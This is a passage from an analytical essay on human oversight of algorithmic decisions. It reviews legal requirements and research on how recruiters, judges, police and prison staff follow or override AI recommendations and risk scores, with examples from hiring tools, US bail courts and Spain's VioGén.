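Other oversight rules mostly concern governments' own use of AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, applies to federal agencies. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes its requirement at the time that "the final decision must be made by a human" when a decision has a high or very high impact. Unlike the AI Act, this requirement specifies who decides but not what that person must be able to do. An official who signed every recommendation without reading it would arguably meet the Canadian requirement, but would not provide effective oversight in the sense of Article 14.

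The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, is much less specific. States that join must ensure oversight that suits the context and the risks, but they work out the details themselves. They can either apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or address those companies' risks in other ways.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21) gave US federal agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including human oversight and training for the people who operate the systems. It does not cover private employers or state courts, which make most of the country's hiring and bail decisions.

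### What a reviewer needs

A deployer could formally comply with all of these requirements and still have a reviewer who can't prevent anything. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective.

*Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing gives no causal power, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores by default. The judge with a risk score of 7 on file has a lot of causal power, because they can release the defendant whatever the score. The recruiter has causal power over the 100 applicants on the screen but none over the other 900, unless the software allows recruiters to open those applications and move them up.

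*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose the right response. The recruiter can read the CVs but may not understand the scores. The judge knows far more about the defendant than the score reflects, but may not know how often people who score 7 miss court. The score can also distort how the judge sees the other facts, since people who see a high number first tend to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the score only after the reviewer has formed a view.

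*Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which requires attention. A recruiter who has read 80 similar CVs may be too tired or bored to notice a problem in the next one. Software that is nearly always right makes this worse, because it becomes rational to pay attention to something else, and people become careless.

*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to everyone's interests. Employers often create a conflict by asking the same recruiter both to guard against unfairness and to invite only the best candidates. A recruiter who corrects an unfair ranking by inviting people with lower scores will appear to be doing the second task badly. Paperwork can have a similar effect, because a judge or recruiter who must explain every override in writing, but never an agreement, has a reason to agree with the system.

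The AI Act covers these conditions unequally. The power to override and the deployer's duty to grant authority support causal power, and the provisions on understanding and interpretation support epistemic access. The clause on automation bias gives some support to self-control. Almost nothing in the Act directly addresses intentions, although the threat of fines gives organisations a motive to comply. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the overseer's job and suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but acknowledges that designers can't stop someone who means harm.

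Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each condition is enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An employer needs both approaches, because the four conditions help it design a reviewer's job, but only results can show whether the reviewer catches errors.

### A step in the decision, or a check on it

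Even a capable reviewer may be placed at the wrong point in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a person who is a necessary step in a decision, like a gate, and a person who can correct a process that otherwise runs without them, like a switch. A recruiter is a gate if the software rejects an applicant only after the recruiter approves the rejection, and a switch if it rejects the applicant after 24 hours unless the recruiter objects.

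Baum and Laux argue that human oversight under Article 14 is a corrective role. The overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so that the risks fall substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" on every rejection takes part in the decision, but the click alone does not count as oversight.

In the example, none of the top 100 applicants gets an interview unless the recruiter picks them. For the other 900, nobody has to approve the rejection and nobody is assigned to step in and change it. The employer could assign someone to read a sample of those applications and advance strong candidates before the rejection emails go out. Reviewing the same sample a month later could improve the ranking for future applicants, but it would be too late to help these.

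The judge is also a necessary step, a role Baum and Laux illustrate with a judge who is given a risk score. A judge who sets aside a score may protect one defendant, but correcting a tool that overestimates risk for a whole group takes a person or body with access to many cases, such as a research office attached to the court.

One person can hold both roles, but it is hard to keep a critical distance from a process while running it. Baum and Laux suggest adding independent overseers at other levels, and Gaube and colleagues describe similar layers. Frontline staff check individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers check that everyone follows the rules. If only one person is available, the software can at least flag when their decisions diverge from an independent benchmark.

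The distinction also explains why a decision can comply with the AI Act and still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue using the SCHUFA judgment. Even if an employer gives its recruiters training, authority and warnings about automation bias, their decisions could still rely so heavily on the score that the law treats them as automated.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

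The four conditions assume that an organisation can make oversight work if it tries hard enough. Ben Green doubts this. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 demanded "meaningful" human involvement. The argument against them has six steps:

1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
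2. That person should correct errors and bias, and take individual circumstances into account.
3. People cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore fails to prevent the harms that led governments to impose it.
5. It still makes flawed systems look safe, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose them to the people who operate them.
6. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as protection against these harms.

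Most of the dispute is about the third step. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. In other studies, people overrode accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice, and explanations sometimes increased their trust in wrong answers. Green also argues more generally that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

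Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that people have caught automated errors in some settings. Green acknowledges one such case, where child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. Green also accepts that better design can help, for example by having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but doubts that it can remove the problem.

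The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Green's evidence is a good reason to doubt that a judge's intuition will make risk scores more accurate on average. But a judge who notices that the file contains another person's conviction has information the software lacks, and can use it without being better at prediction. Oversight is much more promising for factual errors like this than for errors of prediction, and Article 14 does not distinguish between them.

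Gaube and colleagues suggest another reply, because their framework includes people who monitor a system's combined results over days or weeks. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular result, so the evidence against it has little bearing on this slower monitoring. Gaube and colleagues agree with Green, however, that oversight may sometimes be impossible and that poor oversight can create an illusion of control.

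For the fifth step, Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court had concerns about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because the score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, its use needs a better justification than the judge's discretion.

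The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, since a score could matter in close cases and make no difference in this one. But the underlying criticism is right, because discretion helps with an inaccurate score only if the judge can tell that it is wrong. The court had no good evidence that judges can.

It is harder to show that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad systems. Green shows that agencies, developers and courts use human discretion to defend their tools, but they might have adopted the same tools without that defence. The criticism also applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on discretion alone, because the Act has separate requirements on matters such as data and robustness.

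Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. The EU's fundamental rights assessment, required by Article 27, resembles this written justification but doesn't require evidence that oversight works, and it goes to a regulator without any public vote or approval. In most cases Article 27 doesn't cover private employers, so they face no similar requirement.

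### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human nearest to an automated system often takes the blame after a failure. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Green describes such a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than the facial recognition, and said the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Green agrees that these two could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

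Sterz and colleagues propose that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A recruiter who has 36 seconds per CV and no explanation of the scores has little epistemic access and perhaps not much self-control. The manager who set that pace and bought the software may have had all three.

In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one. An employer that plans to hold recruiters responsible for results but gives them no real choice may therefore find that they don't feel responsible. If it disciplines a recruiter over a bad rejection but keeps the same ranking, cut-off and workload, the next applicant faces the same risk.

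## How recruiters act on a system's recommendations

An employer can give its recruiters training, authority and time and still not know whether they catch the software's mistakes. Several research teams have tested this by giving people recommendations and recording how they responded. Recruiters can err by following a wrong recommendation, overriding a right one, or never seeing an applicant the system filtered out. Preventing one of these errors can make another more likely, because recruiters who learn to distrust a system will probably also override more of its right recommendations.

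### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested whether people screening CVs would correct a racially biased system. Their 528 participants came from an online research panel in the United States and were not professional recruiters. In each scenario, they read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The researchers selected four CVs that independent raters had scored as similar in quality. Two of these four candidates were White men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations indicated each candidate's race. The fifth candidate lacked the right qualifications and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

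The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. In some scenarios the AI made no recommendations, and in others it recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In the rest it favoured one group, either completely or about as strongly as real language models had in a simulation.

Without AI, participants favoured neither group. When the system recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-White candidates, they chose a White majority 9% of the time. Participants also followed milder bias closely, favouring White candidates in 75% of cases when the system did so in 74%.

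Converted into selection rates, the 90% figure means that about 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others got an interview, compared with about 75% of each group when there was no AI. The gap is smaller than the 90% figure might lead readers to expect, because everyone had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, but it is still large for equally qualified people.

The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the system never chose a worse one. In any single scenario, the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie, and participants had little chance to notice that the system always broke ties the same way. The experiment therefore shows how a system's bias can affect decisions even when reviewers do nothing obviously wrong. It is weaker evidence that people would reject a clearly better candidate on a system's advice, because the system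 never recommended the unqualified candidate.

Participants also misjudged how much they relied on the recommendations. Those who called the recommendations low quality were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only non-White candidates. Recruiters may therefore be sincere but mistaken when they tell an employer that the score doesn't influence them.

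### Rejecting most of the advice and still shifting with it

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The human resources half chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had solved more sums.

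All participants saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. One group decided from this information alone, and the other two also saw grades from a system. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" system used both, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

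Participants followed neither system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

The generic system still changed who got chosen, even though recruiters often overrode it. Without a system's recommendations, professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians. An employer therefore can't conclude from frequent overrides that its recruiters are correcting the software's bias. A slight push in the same direction across many decisions is enough to change the result for a group, even if most individual decisions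 would have been the same without it.

The overseers also had their own biases. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and the fair system did not remove the overall bias in favour of Germans. These preferences affected choices about as much with AI as without it. This eases the worry that people would use even a fair system to discriminate more precisely, but an affected person can face both the system's bias and the reviewer's.

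In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer. They put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system's recommendations. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, but these professionals might not have used it against their employer's wishes.

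### Overriding recommendations that were right

The best-known experiment on recruiters and AI, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, predates current language models. Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested respondents' maths skills, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision right or wrong. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three tools, and those with a tool knew how accurate it was. Each recruiter practised on 12 applications with feedback before reviewing the 32 that counted. The table gives approximate results for those 32.

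| Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 72% | – | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that a better tool makes recruiters less attentive, so a worse one can produce better decisions. The evidence for less effort is fairly good, since recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool. But recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool, so it would be just as accurate to say that the weaker tool made people work harder.

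The evidence for worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference was borderline significant on a second measure that also counted how confident recruiters were (p = 0.05 to 0.06). In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) also points out that the instructions not only gave different accuracy figures for the two tools but also described one as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

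Collins points to a larger effect in the same data. The 85% accurate tool alone would have scored more than ten points higher than the recruiters who used it. They overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations, which works out to roughly 18 right answers replaced with wrong ones and 8 errors corrected. Recruiters still overrode about 15 of every 100 recommendations from the near-perfect tool, and almost every override was a mistake. Experience didn't help here, as the near-perfect tool raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 points and that of more experienced ones by only 11.

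Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for guessing a maths score from a CV, but the task didn't include the factual errors that a recruiter is better at catching.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule the rating. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. On average, managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

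Workers stayed about 25% longer after the hiring test was introduced, so it contained useful information. But managers who made more exceptions to its recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6–7% shorter stay, or about six days for the median worker, who lasted 99 days. Even this small difference matters, because these employers paid for weeks of training before a new worker was useful.

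Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers who made exceptions knew something the test had missed by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. For greens passed over for a yellow, the difference was only 4% and too imprecise to rely on. At the companies with output data, the researchers also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

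These comparisons do not come from an experiment. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined their offers would look like one who ignored the test. The averages may also hide some managers with good judgement. The study measured how long people stayed, so it cannot show whether the test treated different groups fairly. It does show that overriding a useful system is often a mistake, even when the reviewer has met the candidate.

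### Applicants the recruiter never sees

Participants in the three experiments described so far saw every candidate they had to decide about, but the recruiter in the earlier example sees only 100 of 1,000 candidates.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants are women and all are equally qualified, but the ranking puts 80 men and 20 women in the top 100. A fair recruiter who interviews one in ten people on that list, choosing men and women at the same rate, will see eight men and two women. Men therefore still have four times the chance of an interview. To correct for this by interviewing women at a higher rate, the recruiter would need to know that the ranking was biased, which the list alone does not prove.

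The same arithmetic applies to strong candidates who are missed. If the pool contains 100 strong candidates and the ranking puts 60 of them on the list, 40 are lost before the recruiter starts. If the recruiter then wrongly passes over a fifth of those 60, roughly the rate at which Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode correct answers from the 85% tool, another 12 are lost. In this example, improving the ranking or opening more applications would help far more than improving the recruiter's judgement.

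Language models have added a new reason why a good applicant might miss the shortlist. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* simulated hiring across 24 occupations and found that applicants who wrote their CVs with the same language model as the employer's screening system were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. A recruiter reading that shortlist would see good CVs and no sign that equally qualified applicants had been left out.

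Recruiters can also overlook applicants even when they have access to every application. *Better Together* (2025) reports field experiments with AI interviewers, software that interviews applicants and gives recruiters a report. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some applicants to an AI interview before any recruiter looked at them and sent the others straight to a recruiter. The recruiters received thousands of applications, too many to read in detail. They could save time by concentrating on people who had completed the AI interview and passed its threshold. An applicant who was unwilling to do the AI interview may have received little attention, although no software had rejected them.

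In the trial of 36,862 applicants, the share of candidates who passed the final round was 20 percentage points higher with the AI interview than with ordinary CV screening. This is the best evidence here that recruiters with AI can outperform recruiters without it. It does not show that recruiters improved on the AI's judgement, because recruiters took part in both groups. In a second experiment, every candidate took the AI interview but only some recruiters saw the report, which better isolates the value of the information.

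Employers can also have recruiters look beyond the candidates a system recommends. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, recruiters who use the recommendation algorithm first assess the candidates it suggests. They then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves, so they can still find people the algorithm left out. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares gender fairness in recruiters' responses to the algorithm's list with gender fairness in their own later searches. The comparison with jobs filled without AI is harder to interpret, because recruiters decide for each job whether to consult the algorithm, often based on how difficult the job seems.

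If the recruiter in the example could search the other 900 applicants, some of them would get a second chance, but which ones would depend on the recruiter's own preferences.

### How far the experiments apply to real recruiters

Neither experiment on biased recommendations involved a real vacancy. Wilson and colleagues' setup probably exaggerates how far recruiters would follow a biased system, because participants received a flat $8.65 and the candidates were equally good. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment had money at stake and could see clear differences between applicants, and the system influenced them much less.

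Other differences suggest that the problem could be worse at work. The professionals knew that their system might lead them to discriminate, but a recruiter at work may get no such warning. The professionals also made only 12 choices, so they had little time to get tired.

Professional experience is not clearly a safeguard either. In Wilson and colleagues' data, participants' previous hiring experience did not help predict how they responded to the recommendations. But most participants had little or no such experience, so this is weak evidence about career recruiters.

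In both experiments, which involved different people and tasks, a biased system shifted people's decisions in the direction of its bias. This probably happens in real hiring too, but the 90% figure is not a sensible forecast for a human resources department.

The evidence that recruiters override good advice is stronger, because Hoffman and colleagues found signs of this in tens of thousands of real hires. But they warn that managers' own information may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. A test's accuracy in predicting who will stay in a call-centre job is therefore a poor guide to how well software can choose a head of research.

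### Remedies that researchers have tried

Wilson and colleagues tested an intervention similar to unconscious-bias training. In half the design, participants took an implicit association test before screening CVs, and in the other half they took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and many employers already use such tests in training. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs was about 13% higher among people who took the test first.

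That result is less encouraging than it sounds. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The increase was also measured across all scenarios combined, including those without AI, so the test may have changed how people viewed candidates without making them better at resisting the software. Participants screened the CVs in the same session as the test, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

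Warnings have worked less well. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as much as the fair one. No group used the generic system without a warning, so the warning may have had some effect, but it did not prevent discrimination against women. This result weakens the case for using an on-screen message to satisfy the AI Act's clause on automation bias. A warning may work better if people can see the bias for themselves. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), with 260 participants and German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

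Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate the system was and let them practise with feedback, but they still overrode correct recommendations from a tool they knew was right more than 99% of the time. Collins suggests describing a good tool in more modest terms to keep recruiters alert, but nobody has tested this, and it might lead them to override even more correct recommendations.

Green favours having reviewers form a view before they see the system's output, as do Sterz and colleagues. None of these hiring experiments measured the effect of doing this. Wilson and colleagues' participants completed one scenario without AI first, but they did not then reassess the same candidates with its recommendations. An employer could try this approach cheaply, but would lose much of the time saving that made the software attractive.

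Changing the system has produced clearer results than changing the reviewer. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, removing gender and nationality from the model eliminated the gender gap but not the nationality bias. In the simulations where language models preferred their own writing, simple interventions that made it harder for a model to recognise its own text cut the bias by more than half. These changes also help applicants whose applications no recruiter sees.

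Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies might limit how often managers can override a test. If the test is useful, this could well lead to better hires on average, but applicants whom the test misjudged would lose the one person who could overrule it. A strict enough limit could also make the decisions count as solely automated under EU law.

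## How judges, police and prison staff act on risk scores

Managers who overrode a useful hiring test tended to hire people who left sooner, and officials who override a risk score may make a similar mistake. But a judge often knows things that a hiring manager could not learn from a form. For example, a defendant with a score of 7 may have missed a court date because they were in hospital, and the score counts it like any other missed date. When officials depart from a score, they may be bringing back the errors and biases it was meant to reduce, or they may be using information the tool lacks.

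### From a score to a recommendation

Developers build a risk score such as the PSA's from the records of past defendants, giving points to facts associated with missed court dates or new arrests. Judges often see a recommendation as well as the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a set of rules called the Decision Making Framework turns PSA scores into bail recommendations. The score is a prediction, but the recommendation also includes a policy choice about how much risk justifies cash bail, so a judge can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

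### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 300. If 70 of those released miss court, the court has a record of 70 mistakes. It has no record of how many of the 300 were jailed by mistake, because no one can observe whether they would have come to court if released.

This selective labels problem biases the evidence on overrides in favor of harsh ones. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice risks a visible failure, but a judge who jails someone against its advice can never be shown to be wrong about that person. Counting only recorded failures would therefore make every harsh override look right.

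Judges' release decisions also distort tests of the tools. The high-scoring defendants whom judges release are probably not typical of high scorers, since the judge saw some reason to trust them. If most of them return to court, the tool may appear to overestimate risk, even though its scores might have been accurate for the high scorers kept in jail.

Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) examines the TVR, a risk score that prison staff use when deciding whether to grant prisoners leave. Civio compared the scores with whether prisoners had absconded and found that they were right between 53% and 70% of the time, depending on the risk level. Only prisoners who got leave could abscond, so the comparison can't show how many refusals were unnecessary. The developers designed the tool using a sample of nearly 1,500 prisoners, only 62 of whom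 were women.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Randomisation solves part of the problem. In the made-up example below, a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two groups, and the judge sees risk scores for only one of them.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned to court | 630 | 654 |
| Released and missed court | 70 | 66 |
| Jailed | 300 | 280 |

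Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would return if released. That number, T, is unknown. The judge wrongly jailed T minus 630 people without the score and T minus 654 with it. Whatever T is, the score prevented 24 wrong detentions and four wrong releases. The court still doesn't know how many people it wrongly jailed in total, or who they were.

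*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes the first field experiment of this kind, which the researchers ran in Dane County. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases people on their promise to return. Staff gave the judge the PSA scores and the recommendation in a randomly selected part of the 1,891 cases. The information had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

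*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. It counted a decision as an error if the judge required cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested. The PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

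The comparison with the PSA alone is less direct, because nobody in the trial simply followed the tool's recommendations. When it recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, the researchers could not observe how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so they could only calculate a range for the tool's performance. Cash bail also differs from detention, since some people pay and go home, and judges can add conditions such as drug testing. The trial is good evidence about the choice between a signature bond and cash bail in one county, but much weaker evidence about jailing people.

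The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it, and in about 76% when the judge could. An official who agrees with a tool three times out of four may therefore be influenced by it very little.

### Comparing judges with one another

Most courts will never randomize the use of risk scores, but many assign cases to judges almost at random. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, and some release many more of them than others.

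Suppose the strictest of three judges releases 60% of defendants, and 6% of all the defendants assigned to that judge go free and miss court. The figures are 80% and 10% for the second judge, and 95% and 13% for the third. Each extra five points of release adds one point of missed appearances, so a judge who released everybody could expect about 14% to miss court. This estimate includes the defendants who were jailed, without anyone having to release them. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* uses such differences between judges to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and Black defendants separately.

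The method requires nearly random assignment and assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. It produces averages for groups, so it can show that a court jails too many people with a given score, but not that the court wrongly jailed a particular person.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, built on this approach to study overrides in a large set of bail decisions. The decisions came from one US city, starting in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the paper's publisher, NBER. The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of people. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done. Most of them made overrides that were no better than random.

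The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In an earlier draft, Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. These results are the best evidence that information outside the score can improve decisions, but they are also evidence that most judges don't use it well.

These results seem to contradict the Wisconsin trial, where the judge did better than the tool. This is probably partly because the Wisconsin tool was stricter. In Dane County it recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge, working without it, required cash in about a quarter. Under a stricter rule, more of the people who would misbehave have to post cash, but so do more of those who would not. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared only how well judges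 and the algorithm chose whom to release. The Wisconsin tool might have done better with a different cut-off. The tools, courts and defendants also differed, and neither result establishes how a judge elsewhere would compare with a risk score.

### Kentucky: the same label for different defendants

Since 2011, Kentucky has recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail. Judges can reject this recommendation and often do. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendation.

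A 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright, described in The Intercept (2020), found that judges overrode moderate risk scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

This supports the view that discretion adds bias, but a gap in overrides alone can't prove it, because Black and white defendants with the same score could differ in other ways that judges noticed. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how people in each group would have behaved if released, and they don't know this for many of those held on bail.

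The same article gives an example of relevant information that a score leaves out. Kentucky's tool treated people without a permanent address as high risk, but a manager at the Bail Project, a charity that helps people awaiting trial, said its homeless clients do return to court with its help. A judge who knew a defendant had this help would have a sound reason to override the score.

In a later study, Albright examined the effect of the recommendation separately from the prediction, using a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Judges changed their decisions even when the predicted risk was the same, according to *Who decides?*, McKay's (2025) account for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

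Judges became more lenient even though they learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects them: if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release. The judge may have thought all along that release was reasonable but lacked the protection to order it. Becoming more lenient for that reason would be neither automation bias nor a considered judgement about the defendant.

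The same motive can work against defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual decisions soon afterwards, so a defendant's chance of release depended partly on the hearing date. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the additional detentions did little for public safety.

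### Virginia: judges with a different aim

A judge's override of a risk score can look like a prediction error when the judge was not trying to predict. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what changed when Virginia's courts adopted risk scores for sentencing. In the 2019 version of the paper, people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version, they also found no detectable reduction in imprisonment.

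Judges tended to depart from the recommendations in the same way, by being lenient with young defendants. The tool rated these defendants as high risk because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the ground that young people are less to blame, so the lenient judges were not necessarily wrong about the risk.

Whether the judges in the Virginia study were right to be lenient with young people therefore depends on the purpose of sentencing. If the only aim is to prevent crime, their leniency wasted useful information. If a sentence should also reflect blame, the tool left out a relevant factor, and following it strictly would have punished young people for their age. The choice between these aims belongs to a legislature or a court, and more accurate software wouldn't settle it. For the same reason, a low rate of judges overriding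 the tool is a doubtful target for sentencing.

Dyevre (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Man and machine* and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This makes it less likely that American judges routinely let a score decide for them. It also means that courts have gained less from the scores than supporters promised.

### VioGén: police who rarely change the level

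Critics in Spain usually complain that officials follow the score too closely. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. VioGén then assigns the case one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers kept the level VioGén assigned in 95% of cases.

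*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, gives the same figure but traces it to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Zurita Bayona also contributed to González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas's *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by people involved in the system. The figure predates the current form of VioGén by several years. Eticas at one point reports it as 95% of officers, but it is a share of cases, and it would also fit if every officer changed one risk level in twenty.

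Eticas concludes that the police were delegating their decision to the system. That may be true, but the number alone does not establish it. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a University of Valencia study, reports that officers can raise the level but can't lower it. An officer who thought the level too high would therefore be counted as agreeing with it.

Officers also exercise judgement before there is a risk level to override. To complete the form, they have to judge, for example, how serious the violence was and whether the man is excessively jealous. Two policewomen told the Valencia researchers that almost every item requires the officer to make an assessment, and that the officer's own prejudices inevitably affect it. An override rate doesn't capture these judgements, because two officers could hear the same account, tick different boxes, and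 both accept the result.

The scores would also give officers few obvious occasions to intervene. Martínez Garay discusses a 2016 test by López-Ossorio and colleagues, who followed 407 cases for three months:

| VioGén's assessment | Cases | New reports of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk not appreciated | 211 | 3 |
| Low, medium or high risk | 196 | 17 |

To correct the missed cases, an officer would have had to pick out three women from 211. Raising every woman's risk level would have protected them, but the police do not have the staff to protect everyone closely. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the system less when their workload rises, which is more worrying than the 95% figure.

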